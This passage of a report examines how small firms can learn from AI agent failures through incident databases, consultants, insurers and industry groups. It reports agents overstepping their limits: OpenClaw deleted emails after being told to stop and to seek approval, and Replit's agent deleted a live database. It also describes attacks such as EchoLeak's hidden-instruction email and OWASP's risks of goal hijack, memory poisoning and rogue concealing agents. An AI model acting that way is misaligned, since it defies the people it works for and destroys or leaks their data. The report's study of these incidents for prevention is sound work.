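Readers can learn from these records which safeguards were missing or failed, but seldom which ones worked. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. By the same logic, the £18,000 invoice from the earlier example could qualify if the bookkeeper happened to notice it, but probably not if the product's approval step stopped it.

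### The Agent Incident Registry

To build the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including the existing databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

Every record needs a link to a source that the researchers could open and a word-for-word quotation saying that the event happened. The researchers set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support. The quotation shows that somebody made the claim, but some details may still be wrong. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so this was not an independent test of the labelling.

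The registry separates events that harmed someone from those that only showed harm was possible. It also sorts them by how they became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
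| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. This share depends mostly on the mix of records, so it isn't the chance that an agent causes harm. If researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations, and again only five involved harm, the share would fall to about 24% even if no agent had become safer. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the agents in use, or of all the tasks they did, including the ones that went well, which nobody reports to the registry.

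The same problem affects a comparison that a small firm would want. Among the records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve harm, compared with 8% of those about agents that had to ask for approval. This gap is weak evidence for approvals, because only 25 records are about agents that needed them, and 23 of those are disclosures or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm however the agent is set up. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of records, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 41% for those with approvals. There are too few records for the adjusted figures to show whether approvals help, so the case for them has to rest on how agents work.

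The registry is better at showing what safety tests leave out. InjecAgent, which tests only attacks, combines 62 attacks with 17 tools that a user might give an agent. By the registry's classification, InjecAgent's cases resemble only three of the twelve settings in which agents have failed or proved vulnerable: office assistants, web browsers and coding tools. To cover failures that involve no attacker, a tester would have to vary the workload, permissions, stored data and means of recovery. For example, a vendor could give its agent an inbox of 50,000 harmless messages and check whether the agent still follows its instructions at the end.

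Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells security products for agents. This could have affected which events they collected and how they labelled them. They plan a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it wasn't running when they completed the data. Their warnings against using the registry to calculate failure rates or rank vendors count in their favour, since alarming figures would presumably help sell security products.

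### An accountancy firm looks for email failures

Suppose a ten-person accountancy firm wants an agent to read clients' emails, file the attachments and draft replies. One partner spends an afternoon finding out what has gone wrong elsewhere.

Someone at a small firm can find *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database through a web search. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had tried to delete emails from her inbox. She had told it to ask for approval first, and it carried on after she repeatedly ordered it to stop. The description includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", when the software condenses earlier material to give the model room to continue.

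The partner learns more from the press. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the agent had worked well on a "toy inbox" but that her real inbox was too big and triggered the compaction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but didn't know whether she had missed one. This explanation is Yue's own, and she was not entirely sure of it.

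The record is still useful, because the partner could conclude from it that she should test the agent on a copy of the firm's full inbox and remove its permission to delete instead of asking it not to. But she has to work this out herself, because the incident database has no field for preventive steps. As with Lemkin's database, the failure probably became news because of who it happened to.

The OECD's monitor also lists the event, but its summary is less helpful. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's title describes only an attempt. The summary mentions that Yue had to intervene physically, but gives no technical cause. The deletion seems to appear again five days later in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), together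 with a flaw that let malicious websites take control of OpenClaw agents.

The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This inflates the count. It could also easily leave a good explanation outside the original record, because finding the cause of a failure often takes longer than four days.

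The Agent Incident Registry also lists a danger the partner may not have considered. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. The registry labels this case, known as EchoLeak, as demonstrated rather than real harm, because nobody documented a customer it harmed. EchoLeak matters at least as much as Yue's lost emails to a firm that keeps clients' tax records in an inbox that any stranger can email. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out demonstrations that harmed nobody, so a partner who searched only there could miss EchoLeak.

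The registry has fields for safeguards and remedies, but the sources often lack the details to fill them. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487, which is unfortunate because the partner's most important decision is which tools to let the agent use.

She would get less from the other two collections. The MIT tracker would add labels to records she can already read in the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC would let her filter entries by industry, but the entries may not explain the incidents. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 poster by Turri and Dzombak, compared AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database and a third collection. It found that all three tended to record an incident's location and sector but missed critical information about causes and responses.

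| Database | What it offers the firm | Technical cause | Preventive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yue's emails | Yue's own explanation | No field for one |
| OECD monitor | The same event, apparently twice | Not in the summaries | Not in the summaries |
| Agent Incident Registry | EchoLeak | An email containing hidden instructions | Has a field, but sources often lack details |
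| MIT tracker | Labels for AI Incident Database records | Only stage and intent | Not among its labels |
| AIAAIC | Entries by industry and technology | Poorly covered in 2022 | Poorly covered in 2022 |

A longer search with each database's own tools might find closer matches. But an afternoon of searching is already a lot for a firm of ten, and the partner still has to know that "context compaction" is worth reading about.

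### Matching by use instead of product

The partner could also search the AI Incident Database for the name of the product she plans to buy. A search for OpenClaw would return the case of Yue's emails and one in which an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. If she planned to buy a different product, she might never see Yue's case, even though her agent would be doing much the same job.

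Matching incidents to firms by AI model has two problems, according to *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026). A widely used model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications, and an incident involving a completely different model may be highly relevant. Ordinary software flaws are easier to match because they exist in the code whether or not anyone is using it, so a catalogue can list the affected products. But a language model that invents a legal citation may be working as designed, since it is built to produce plausible text. It does harm when somebody uses it for a job that needs true citations. The paper therefore argues for matching incidents to firms by intended use.

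Matching a company's AI systems to relevant incidents is difficult because incident reports describe what went wrong but rarely what the system was for. Companies do describe what their systems are for, but they mix this with notes on data handling and approvals. Kornilova and colleagues present a method, developed by the AI governance company Trustible, that rewrites both the incident reports and the companies' descriptions before comparing them.

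A language model first reads an incident and writes the statement of purpose that someone might have written before the system went into use. For Yue's agent, this might be "sort a busy person's inbox and suggest messages to delete". The model then condenses the firm's description of its plan into the same form, such as "read clients' emails, file attachments and draft replies". Other software turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the incidents whose embeddings are most similar to the firm's. These two statements share almost no words, but their embeddings should be fairly similar.

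A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used this measure for a related task, finding which of 815 incidents a new report belongs to. Models that compare meanings did better than methods that look for shared words, and using full descriptions instead of titles alone improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. Matching a firm's plan to someone else's accident is probably much harder, because they don't share the names, places and dates that two articles about the same event usually do. Kornilova and colleagues don't report how often their matches are relevant.

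They do acknowledge other limits. The method can find only what is in the database, so a firm that gets no match shouldn't conclude its plan is safe. The language model may also misstate a system's purpose. Trustible has a commercial interest in the method. It sponsors the AI Incident Database and employs Kornilova, although the database's stated policy is not to accept paid articles.

Matching by use can also miss lessons that apply to many uses. The agent that deleted a live database at Replit was building an app, so it would rank low for an accountancy firm with an email agent. Yet Lemkin and Yue had nearly the same problem, because each had told an agent not to do something that it still had the access to do. A search by what an agent can do, such as delete, send or pay, would find both cases. The Agent Incident Registry would be the natural place for such a search if its sources recorded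 the agents' access.

Kornilova and colleagues designed the method for organisations that keep an inventory of their AI systems and may need to hide parts of it. A small firm has an advantage here, because the partner can describe her only agent in a sentence. She may not need special software. The AI Incident Database is free to download, and she could ask an ordinary chatbot to search it for agents that do similar work or have similar permissions. She would then have to check its findings against the sources, because a chatbot can misreport incidents.

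### Do firms change anything as a result?

Public AI incident databases had existed for several years when Turri and Dzombak asked how people were learning from them. They noted that the causes of AI failures were still hard to identify and that incidents kept occurring. They reported that more than 60 organisations used the AIAAIC database, but did not say what those organisations did with it.

The AI Incident Database lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers and researchers among its users but gives no user figures. Most of the uses Russo and colleagues list are academic, such as studies of regulation, an experiment in teaching students about AI harms, and assessments of ethical risk in healthcare and hiring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says Time magazine and the World Disasters Report have used its tracker to report on trends.

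Two uses of incident databases come closer to preventing failures. Kumar and colleagues are using their registry to generate realistic scenarios for testing agents, and Trustible's method connects incidents to systems that companies run. But none of these works measures whether a firm of any size changed a permission, cancelled a plan or had fewer accidents after consulting a database, so we can't tell from them whether the databases have prevented many failures or hardly any.

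As with the service bureaus, an afternoon spent searching an incident database is more useful to someone who can apply the lesson many times. For example, an adviser who had read about Incident 1542 could ask all her clients whether their agents can delete email.

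## What do consultants and insurers pass on?

Consultants and insurers can both apply what they learn from one client to many others. Consultants sell it as advice, while insurers can use it to decide what to ask applicants, what conditions to set and how much to charge.

### McKinsey's six lessons

Suppose the mail-order company that lost 1,100 customer records hires a consultancy to find out why. The consultants see the logs, the permissions and the engineer's ticket. If two of their earlier clients had similar trouble, the consultants will probably find the cause quickly, which is the advantage Attewell saw in such firms. But they have to keep their clients' secrets. When they write about the case a year later, they may describe the company as "a retailer that improved its customer data by adding checks", and readers wouldn't learn that an agent had deleted customer records.

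The consultancy McKinsey has published the best-known advice of this kind about agents. In *One year of agentic AI*, Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) drew six lessons from more than 50 agent projects that the firm had led and dozens of others.

| Lesson | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the whole workflow instead of concentrating on the agent | A legal-services provider logged every correction its users made and used them to improve its agents | What happened at companies that didn't redesign |
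| Use simpler tools where they will do | Agents extracted complex information at a financial company | A project where an agent was the wrong choice |
| Test agents against experts' judgement | A bank refined its criteria whenever agent and staff disagreed | How often they disagreed |
| Track every step | A legal-services provider traced a drop in accuracy to poor data from some users | The size of the drop and what it cost |
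| Reuse parts of agents | No case, but a claimed saving of 30–50% of "nonessential work" | How McKinsey measured the saving |
| Plan where people fit in | Lawyers approve the claims and dollar amounts that agents extract | How many errors the lawyers caught |

Yee and colleagues don't name any of the clients, and the legal-services examples may all come from one company. They mention that some companies have rehired people where agents failed, but not how many companies or what went wrong. They also don't say how many of the 50 projects failed, so readers can't check whether projects that followed the six lessons did better than the rest. Nearly all the examples end well, which adds to the undersampling of failure.

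The drop in accuracy is the most useful example for another firm because both its cause and a remedy are known. The team had recorded each step, whereas many companies track only the outcome and can't tell where a mistake began. A firm of ten people could act on this by choosing a product that shows the steps its agent took, in order. The advice on testing is harder to follow, since experts may have to write out thousands of correct answers for a complex agent.

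McKinsey was mainly explaining how to get value from agents, so its six lessons concern disappointing projects more than accidents. None is about attackers or about limiting what an agent can delete or send.

Consultants can describe a failure in more detail when it doesn't involve a client's secrets. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman in mid-2025, Reeve and Behrens describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude $1,000 and a small office shop to run for a month. The model sold metal cubes at a loss. It agreed to stop giving discounts to employees, who made up 99% of its customers, but resumed them within days.

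Reeve and Behrens also give failure rates. In their own tests, leading models were about 90% reliable on passages from companies' annual reports, but closer to 50% on a whole report. They add that errors multiply over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and nobody corrects its mistakes along the way, then

chance of finishing *n* steps correctly = *p*ⁿ

At 80% per step, an agent gets through five steps correctly only about a third of the time.

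The formula still holds, but the reliability figures are dated, as is Gartner's assessment of agents from the same summer. The advice on buying has lasted better. Reeve and Behrens recommend avoiding vendors that won't let customers test the product on their own data or won't discuss how it might fail. The letting agency's manager could ask a vendor about both in one phone call.

### The version for mid-sized firms

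McKinsey writes for large companies, but other advisers adapt such research for smaller ones. *What Enterprise AI Deployments Taught the Mid-Market*, by the accounting and advisory firm Withum, tells mid-sized firms that they can "learn from enterprise failures without paying enterprise tuition". Accountants are the people British small businesses most often ask about technology, so articles like this may reach more of those businesses than McKinsey's do.

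Withum's article overlaps only in part with McKinsey's six lessons. Both tell companies to fix a process before automating it. Withum also complains that large companies ran 20 pilots without sharing infrastructure between them, which is close to McKinsey's lesson about reuse. It doesn't mention tracking an agent's steps or having people check its work, and it mentions agents only as an example of what companies tried too early. These omissions may not have been deliberate, since Withum cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people rather than the six lessons.

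Withum adds that firms should clean up their data first, run two or three pilots and expect a return within 90 days. It presents small budgets and the lack of a data science team as advantages because they force a firm to keep things simple. This may be partly true, but a firm without specialists has nobody to notice when its agent merges the wrong records.

Withum states research findings more strongly than its sources do. Project NANDA wrote that the vast majority of AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Withum reports that 95% of them "fail entirely" and rejects the milder word "underperform". It also cites McKinsey's finding that 21% of companies had redesigned their workflows, then adds that the other 79% "bolted AI onto existing broken processes", though some of those companies may have had processes that worked.

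Withum also reports a Gartner prediction that companies will abandon 60% of AI projects by the end of 2026 for lack of suitable data. A few paragraphs later, the same article lists a "60% abandonment rate" among the results of what large companies did in 2023 and 2024, presenting the prediction as something that had already happened.

Withum's article gives sensible advice about budgets and data, but it would leave readers with an exaggerated idea of how often AI fails, and it doesn't warn them about permissions. Withum also tells readers that "enterprise failures are catalogued", though existing catalogues seldom give a cause. One article can't show how advisers in general handle research.

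### Does the advice follow the fees?

The McKinsey paper ends with an address for requesting a demonstration from the firm's software unit, and Withum's article promotes the firm's own AI service. Both stress problems that take a long time to fix, such as badly designed workflows and untidy data. Tottenham's two years of merging records suggests that these problems are real, but advisers also profit from helping to fix them.

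Suppose a consultant charges £800 a day. She might sell ten days of work, for £8,000, by advising the letting agency to map all its processes before using an AI agent. Advising the manager to switch on approval for deletions would lead to a five-minute job worth about £8. A conscientious consultant would recommend the setting anyway, but she has less reason to write a sales article about it.

Consultants also have a reason to be candid about failures, because a client who feels misled may hire someone else next time and tell other companies why. In its second lesson, McKinsey warns companies against using agents where simpler tools would do. That advice could lose it some agent projects, though it can also sell help with the simpler tools.

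Consultants' reputations suffer more from failures that clients can see. Clients notice a project that runs six months late, but not an accident that good advice prevented. Small firms may also hire a consultant only once, so the consultant has little repeat business to lose. Their accountant, by contrast, comes back every year and would have to face the owner after giving bad advice.

It is harder to tell whether consultants spread good practice or just the current fashion. Researchers measured the consultants' results in the Colombian trial, but published lists of lessons don't get tested this way. Withum calls the research by McKinsey, BCG and Gartner "remarkably consistent" and treats this as a reason to believe it, but advisers repeating the same fashionable idea would also agree. Comparing firms that followed the advice with similar firms that didn't would help separate the two explanations.

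### How an insurer could carry a lesson

An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing accidents than a consultant does, because it pays for them. It also hears from all its customers at least once a year, when they renew, and these include business owners who never read articles about AI.

An insurer learns from claims what went wrong at many firms and how much it cost. The insurer can use this to decide what to ask new customers, which safeguards to require, which losses to exclude and how much to charge.

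For example, suppose a letting agency has a 2% chance each year of losing £20,000 because its AI agent deletes records, and that requiring approval for deletions halves the chance. The expected loss falls from £400 to £200 a year, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to £200 to agencies that require approval. The discount would give the agency's manager a reason to require approval even if she had never heard of anyone losing records.

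The insurer first has to discover that approvals make this difference. If it covers 1,000 agencies with approvals and 1,000 without, it can expect about 10 claims from the first group and 20 from the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one year in fifteen. The insurer also has to know which agencies had approvals switched on when they lost their records. Finally, it has to make sure that agencies claiming the discount keep approvals switched on.

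A question on an insurance application can help even before any of this data exists. An owner who has to state whether her AI agent can delete records without approval learns that the insurer thinks it matters. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about how customers govern their AI.

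Most insurers have little to base such questions on. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market. The organisers warned that the answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data", and added that insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI.

Public records don't fill the gap. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings* that the research organisation RAND found that 599 of 713 generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that only use AI rarely appear in these figures. An insurer could learn a lot from them about copyright, but almost nothing about how AI might fail when managing a heating company's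 calendar.

Insurers may also be tempted to reuse their cybersecurity questions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, examined 357 public AI incidents and found that no standard security measure would have helped in 329 of them (92%). Many public incidents are deepfakes that no safeguard at the victim's firm could have stopped, so her percentage isn't the share of agent accidents that ordinary security would miss. The limit she identifies still applies directly to agents, because standard security measures can establish who is logging in but not whether an agent with permission to act is making a good decision.

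### Exclusions came before cover

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by preparing to exclude it from coverage. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms for excluding generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. All but 123 were for policy types that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

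These are counts of filings, not of policies or firms. An insurer that files an exclusion gains the option to use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions. The largest group of insurers it identified had policies that neither covered nor excluded AI, and their customers might have to go to court to find out whether they were covered.

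When an insurer does apply an exclusion, the policyholder can lose a lot of cover. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That would include the model inside almost any current agent. Under the broadest form, the link to AI matters more than how much of the job AI did. If a heating company's agent emails a customer the wrong instructions for refilling a boiler and the kitchen floods, the company's insurer might not pay for the damage.

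An owner learns very little from an exclusion. She learns that her insurer is worried, but not which failures worry it or what she could change. Firms get the same exclusion whether they require approval for everything or for nothing. Knowing that she is uninsured might at least make an owner more careful, but Kenneally thinks that companies often don't know. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

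Small firms can't count on their vendors to pay instead. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other AI model makers offer comparable terms. If the heating company's £40-a-month agent came with the same limit, the company could recover at most £480.

Some insurers sell cover for AI, but much of it suits larger companies. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million, and Testudo aims at medium-sized and large businesses. AXA XL covers firms that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, which rules out most small firms. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

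HSB, a specialist insurer, announced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized firms in March 2026. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, firms can get it only through other insurers, which will add it to their own policies once regulators approve. It covers lawsuits over injury, property damage and advertising, so it would probably not help a letting agency restore its own tenant records.

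### A standard tied to cover

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, is trying to use insurance to pass on safety lessons. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers technical, legal and operational safeguards, and it insures companies whose agents meet the standard. "We're going to be tracking, where does it go wrong," its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025).

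In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, became the first company to get an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard. The policy covers what the agents do after customers deploy them. Certification puts an AI system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile situations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. CSIS reports that outside evaluators repeat their checks every quarter.

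A heating company that has an ElevenLabs agent answer its phone therefore benefits from tests it could not have afforded. But the tests can't check which calendar the company connected or whether anyone reviews the bookings. Simulated attacks may also miss an agent that double-books engineers during ordinary calls.

AIUC both sets the standard and sells the insurance. A lenient standard would bring in more customers, but AIUC would then have to pay when a certified agent failed. The prospect of paying is a stronger reason to be strict if losses arrive quickly. AIUC has sold too few policies, over too short a time, for anyone to know which incentive has more effect.

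Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer wouldn't have to rely on customers' answers on a form, and it would see near misses that no incident database collects. If it blocked the same kind of deletion at 50 firms in a month, it could warn its other customers the next day. But it would have a commercial reason to keep that knowledge from rival insurers, and customers would have to let it watch their agents.

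### Did cyber insurance make companies safer?

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware, is the closest test of these hopes. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The theory was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

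Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this didn't happen, although the market grew. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and afterwards doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

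Closer inspection would have cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor with a shorter application form. Insurers' claims records were also often incomplete. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers whom insurers supply after a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. When that happens, the insurer pays the claim without learning what would have prevented the breach.

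Others think insurers did more good. Tech Policy Press credits their caution in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. CSIS claims in one paper that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but later in the paper accepts that insurers "priced risk without disciplining it" because they couldn't verify what customers did. Fathom, which sponsored the paper, promotes independent verification of AI systems and so has an interest in that explanation.

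These accounts can be reconciled. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes required multi-factor authentication, but point out that a company can turn it on and still leave some old accounts unprotected. Insurers may have been fairly good at spreading a simple measure they could ask about on a form, but poor at making sure that customers used it well. Neither of Schwarcz and Wolff's articles compares breaches at insured firms with breaches at similar uninsured ones, so the size of any effect remains uncertain.

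Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Even if they are right, that growth might not make anyone's agent safer, since cyber insurance reached that size while most insurers still priced by revenue and industry.

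The most promising lessons for a small firm are those an insurer can reduce to one question with a clear answer, such as whether an AI agent needs approval to delete records in bulk. An insurer could add that question to next year's renewal form without waiting for enough claims to calculate a discount. The insurer would find it much harder to ask whether the owner still reads what she approves.

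## What do industry groups share, and does it reach small firms?

Industry groups help work out which questions about AI agents are worth adding to an insurer's renewal form. Some publish guidance that anyone can read. Others run a closed exchange, in which members tell each other about attacks and mistakes they wouldn't describe in public. The letting agency's manager can read the guidance, but it leaves out most of what happened to the firms whose experience it draws on. She can't see the fuller accounts shared in a closed exchange because she isn't a member.

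### OWASP's ten risks

The best-known open guidance on agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers have published lists of common software weaknesses for more than 20 years. In December 2025 it released a list of ten risks for AI agents, crediting more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025).

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* how they and their colleagues produced the list. Starting in February 2025, the group published a catalogue of threats to agents and then several guides. It then circulated a draft of the list, received thousands of comments, and asked a board of experts to review the result. The board included people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, Cisco and the US standards agency, NIST. The announcement doesn't mention any count of incidents, so the list probably reflects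 what experts consider important rather than how often each failure happens.

The list is free to read because volunteers, their employers and sponsors cover its costs. Many of the employers sell agents or security products, which gives them a reason to make the risks sound urgent. But they also compete, which probably makes it hard for any one of them to make the list favour its own product.

| Risk | What can happen | Event named in the announcement |
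|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden instructions turn an agent to an attacker's purpose | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | An agent does damage with a legitimate tool | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent go far beyond its intended role | None |
| Supply chain weakness | Someone tampers with a component the agent uses | GitHub exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | Plain-language instructions lead an agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
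| Memory poisoning | False information in an agent's memory changes its later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure messages between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| Cascading failure | A false signal spreads through a series of automated steps | None |
| Exploited trust | A polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | None |
| Rogue agent | An agent conceals things or acts on its own | Replit deletion |

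Only some of these risks come from the experience of the first firms to adopt agents, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe them all that way and call them "not theoretical". Replit's customer lost a live database, but EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and the announcement describes no event for four of the entries.

Most of the advice in the entry on exploited trust is more useful to people who build agents than to people who rent them. According to Aikido, a company that sells security software, the remedies are to force a confirmation before sensitive actions, keep logs that nobody can alter, show risks clearly and avoid persuasive language. Suppose the letting agency's AI agent proposes to delete 30 "former tenants", with a confident explanation that they have all moved out. A forced confirmation would give the manager a chance to stop it, and a clear warning could show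 her that four of them paid rent this month. She can look for a product that asks for confirmation, but only its maker can change the logs or the wording.

A catalogue of risks also leaves out much that an account of a failure would include. The OWASP announcement cites the Replit deletion as an example of a rogue agent, which draws attention to the agent's behaviour. A florist who reads only about rogue agents wouldn't know to ask whether her experiments and live records share a database.

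Kumar and colleagues matched each of the 451 records about software agents in the Agent Incident Registry to at least one OWASP risk. A reader worried about memory poisoning can therefore look up where it has happened or where researchers have shown that it could.

Small firms may benefit from the list more through their vendors than by reading it themselves. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon refer to OWASP's threat catalogue in their products or build it in. Lovable, a competitor of Replit, is leading contributions to a guide on using AI to build apps securely. Some owners may not know they need the advice. Keren Katz, who helped lead work on the list and manages AI security at the security company Tenable, said that firms are often exposed to attacks "without realizing that agents are running in their environments" (OWASP (2025)).

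Governments also pay for open guidance. Australia's industry department funded *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on consultations with ten people about industry practice. It runs to more than 100 pages and focuses on AI agents that deal with other AI agents, so few letting agents will read it. But its licence lets anyone adapt it, even commercially, so a trade association could turn the relevant pages into a checklist.

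### How banks share warnings

In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged industries such as banking and electricity to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The financial industry started one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It is a non-profit whose members are financial firms, and larger firms pay higher fees.

Suppose a bank notices emails that imitate one of its suppliers and ask for payment to a new account. Its analyst reports them to the centre, with or without the bank's name. The centre's staff check the report against others and send an alert to members. If three more banks reply that they have seen the same sender, all members learn within hours that the emails are part of a campaign and can block them.

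Whoever shares a warning labels it with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use worldwide, to show members whom they may tell.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it directly |
| Amber | Their organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| Green | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

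A stricter version of amber bars sharing with clients. This matters to small firms because they are clients of banks, software companies and accountants. A bank that learned of a fraud aimed at letting agencies could warn the agencies that bank with it under ordinary amber, but not under the strict version.

This arrangement solves part of the problem that kept the mail-order company silent about its 1,100 deleted records. A company that reports anonymously to a closed group risks less embarrassment than one that publishes, and it gets other members' warnings in return. But a fraudulent sender's address is unusually easy to share, because another bank can block it in a minute without understanding much about the attack. To act on a warning about the mail-order company's deletions, each recipient would have to examine its own agent, which takes know-how.

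### Who contributes, and who benefits

Economists have studied the incentives in these centres with mathematical models. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn showed that firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm does best by using the others' information and withholding its own. If enough members free ride, little information is shared and firms invest too little in security.

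The steel minimills dealt with free riding by helping people who had know-how to offer in return. A centre with thousands of members can't do this as easily. Anonymity makes firms willing to report, but it also makes free riding harder to prevent, because members can't see who never reports anything.

Small members are likely to be among those that share nothing, because a firm without a security analyst has little to report. This does no direct harm, since other members can still use a warning after a small bank has read it. It becomes a problem only if the large members get tired of supplying most of the reports.

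Small members may also benefit less. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, from *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), larger firms gain more from sharing, and sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries. The second finding fits poorly with the trial in Nanchang, where rivals were less willing to pass on news of a grant. Neither of these papers measured what members of a real centre did.

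One plausible reason for small firms to benefit less is the time it takes to read alerts. If a centre sends 20 alerts a day and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes an hour a day, or an eighth of one person's time. For a letting agency with twelve staff, that is about one in every 100 hours worked, mostly spent on alerts that don't concern it. For a bank with 5,000 staff, it is one in 40,000.

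Local governments in the United States have this difficulty. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many of them have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Their centre, the Multi-State ISAC, relied on federal money to offer free membership until 2025 and now charges for it. It is taking part in a pilot with OpenAI to test whether AI can help such organisations find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. If AI can also pick out the few alerts that matter to each firm, small members would get much more from membership.

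Membership doesn't remove the fear of lawsuits, either. The US government recently revived a forum where companies can discuss threats with officials, but without the liability protections of its predecessor. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the health industry centre's security chief, Errol Weiss, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. If large hospitals with their own lawyers feel unable to speak freely, a small firm is unlikely to feel safer.

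### The exchanges for AI

Several closed exchanges for AI now exist or are in preparation.

| Exchange | Who takes part | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
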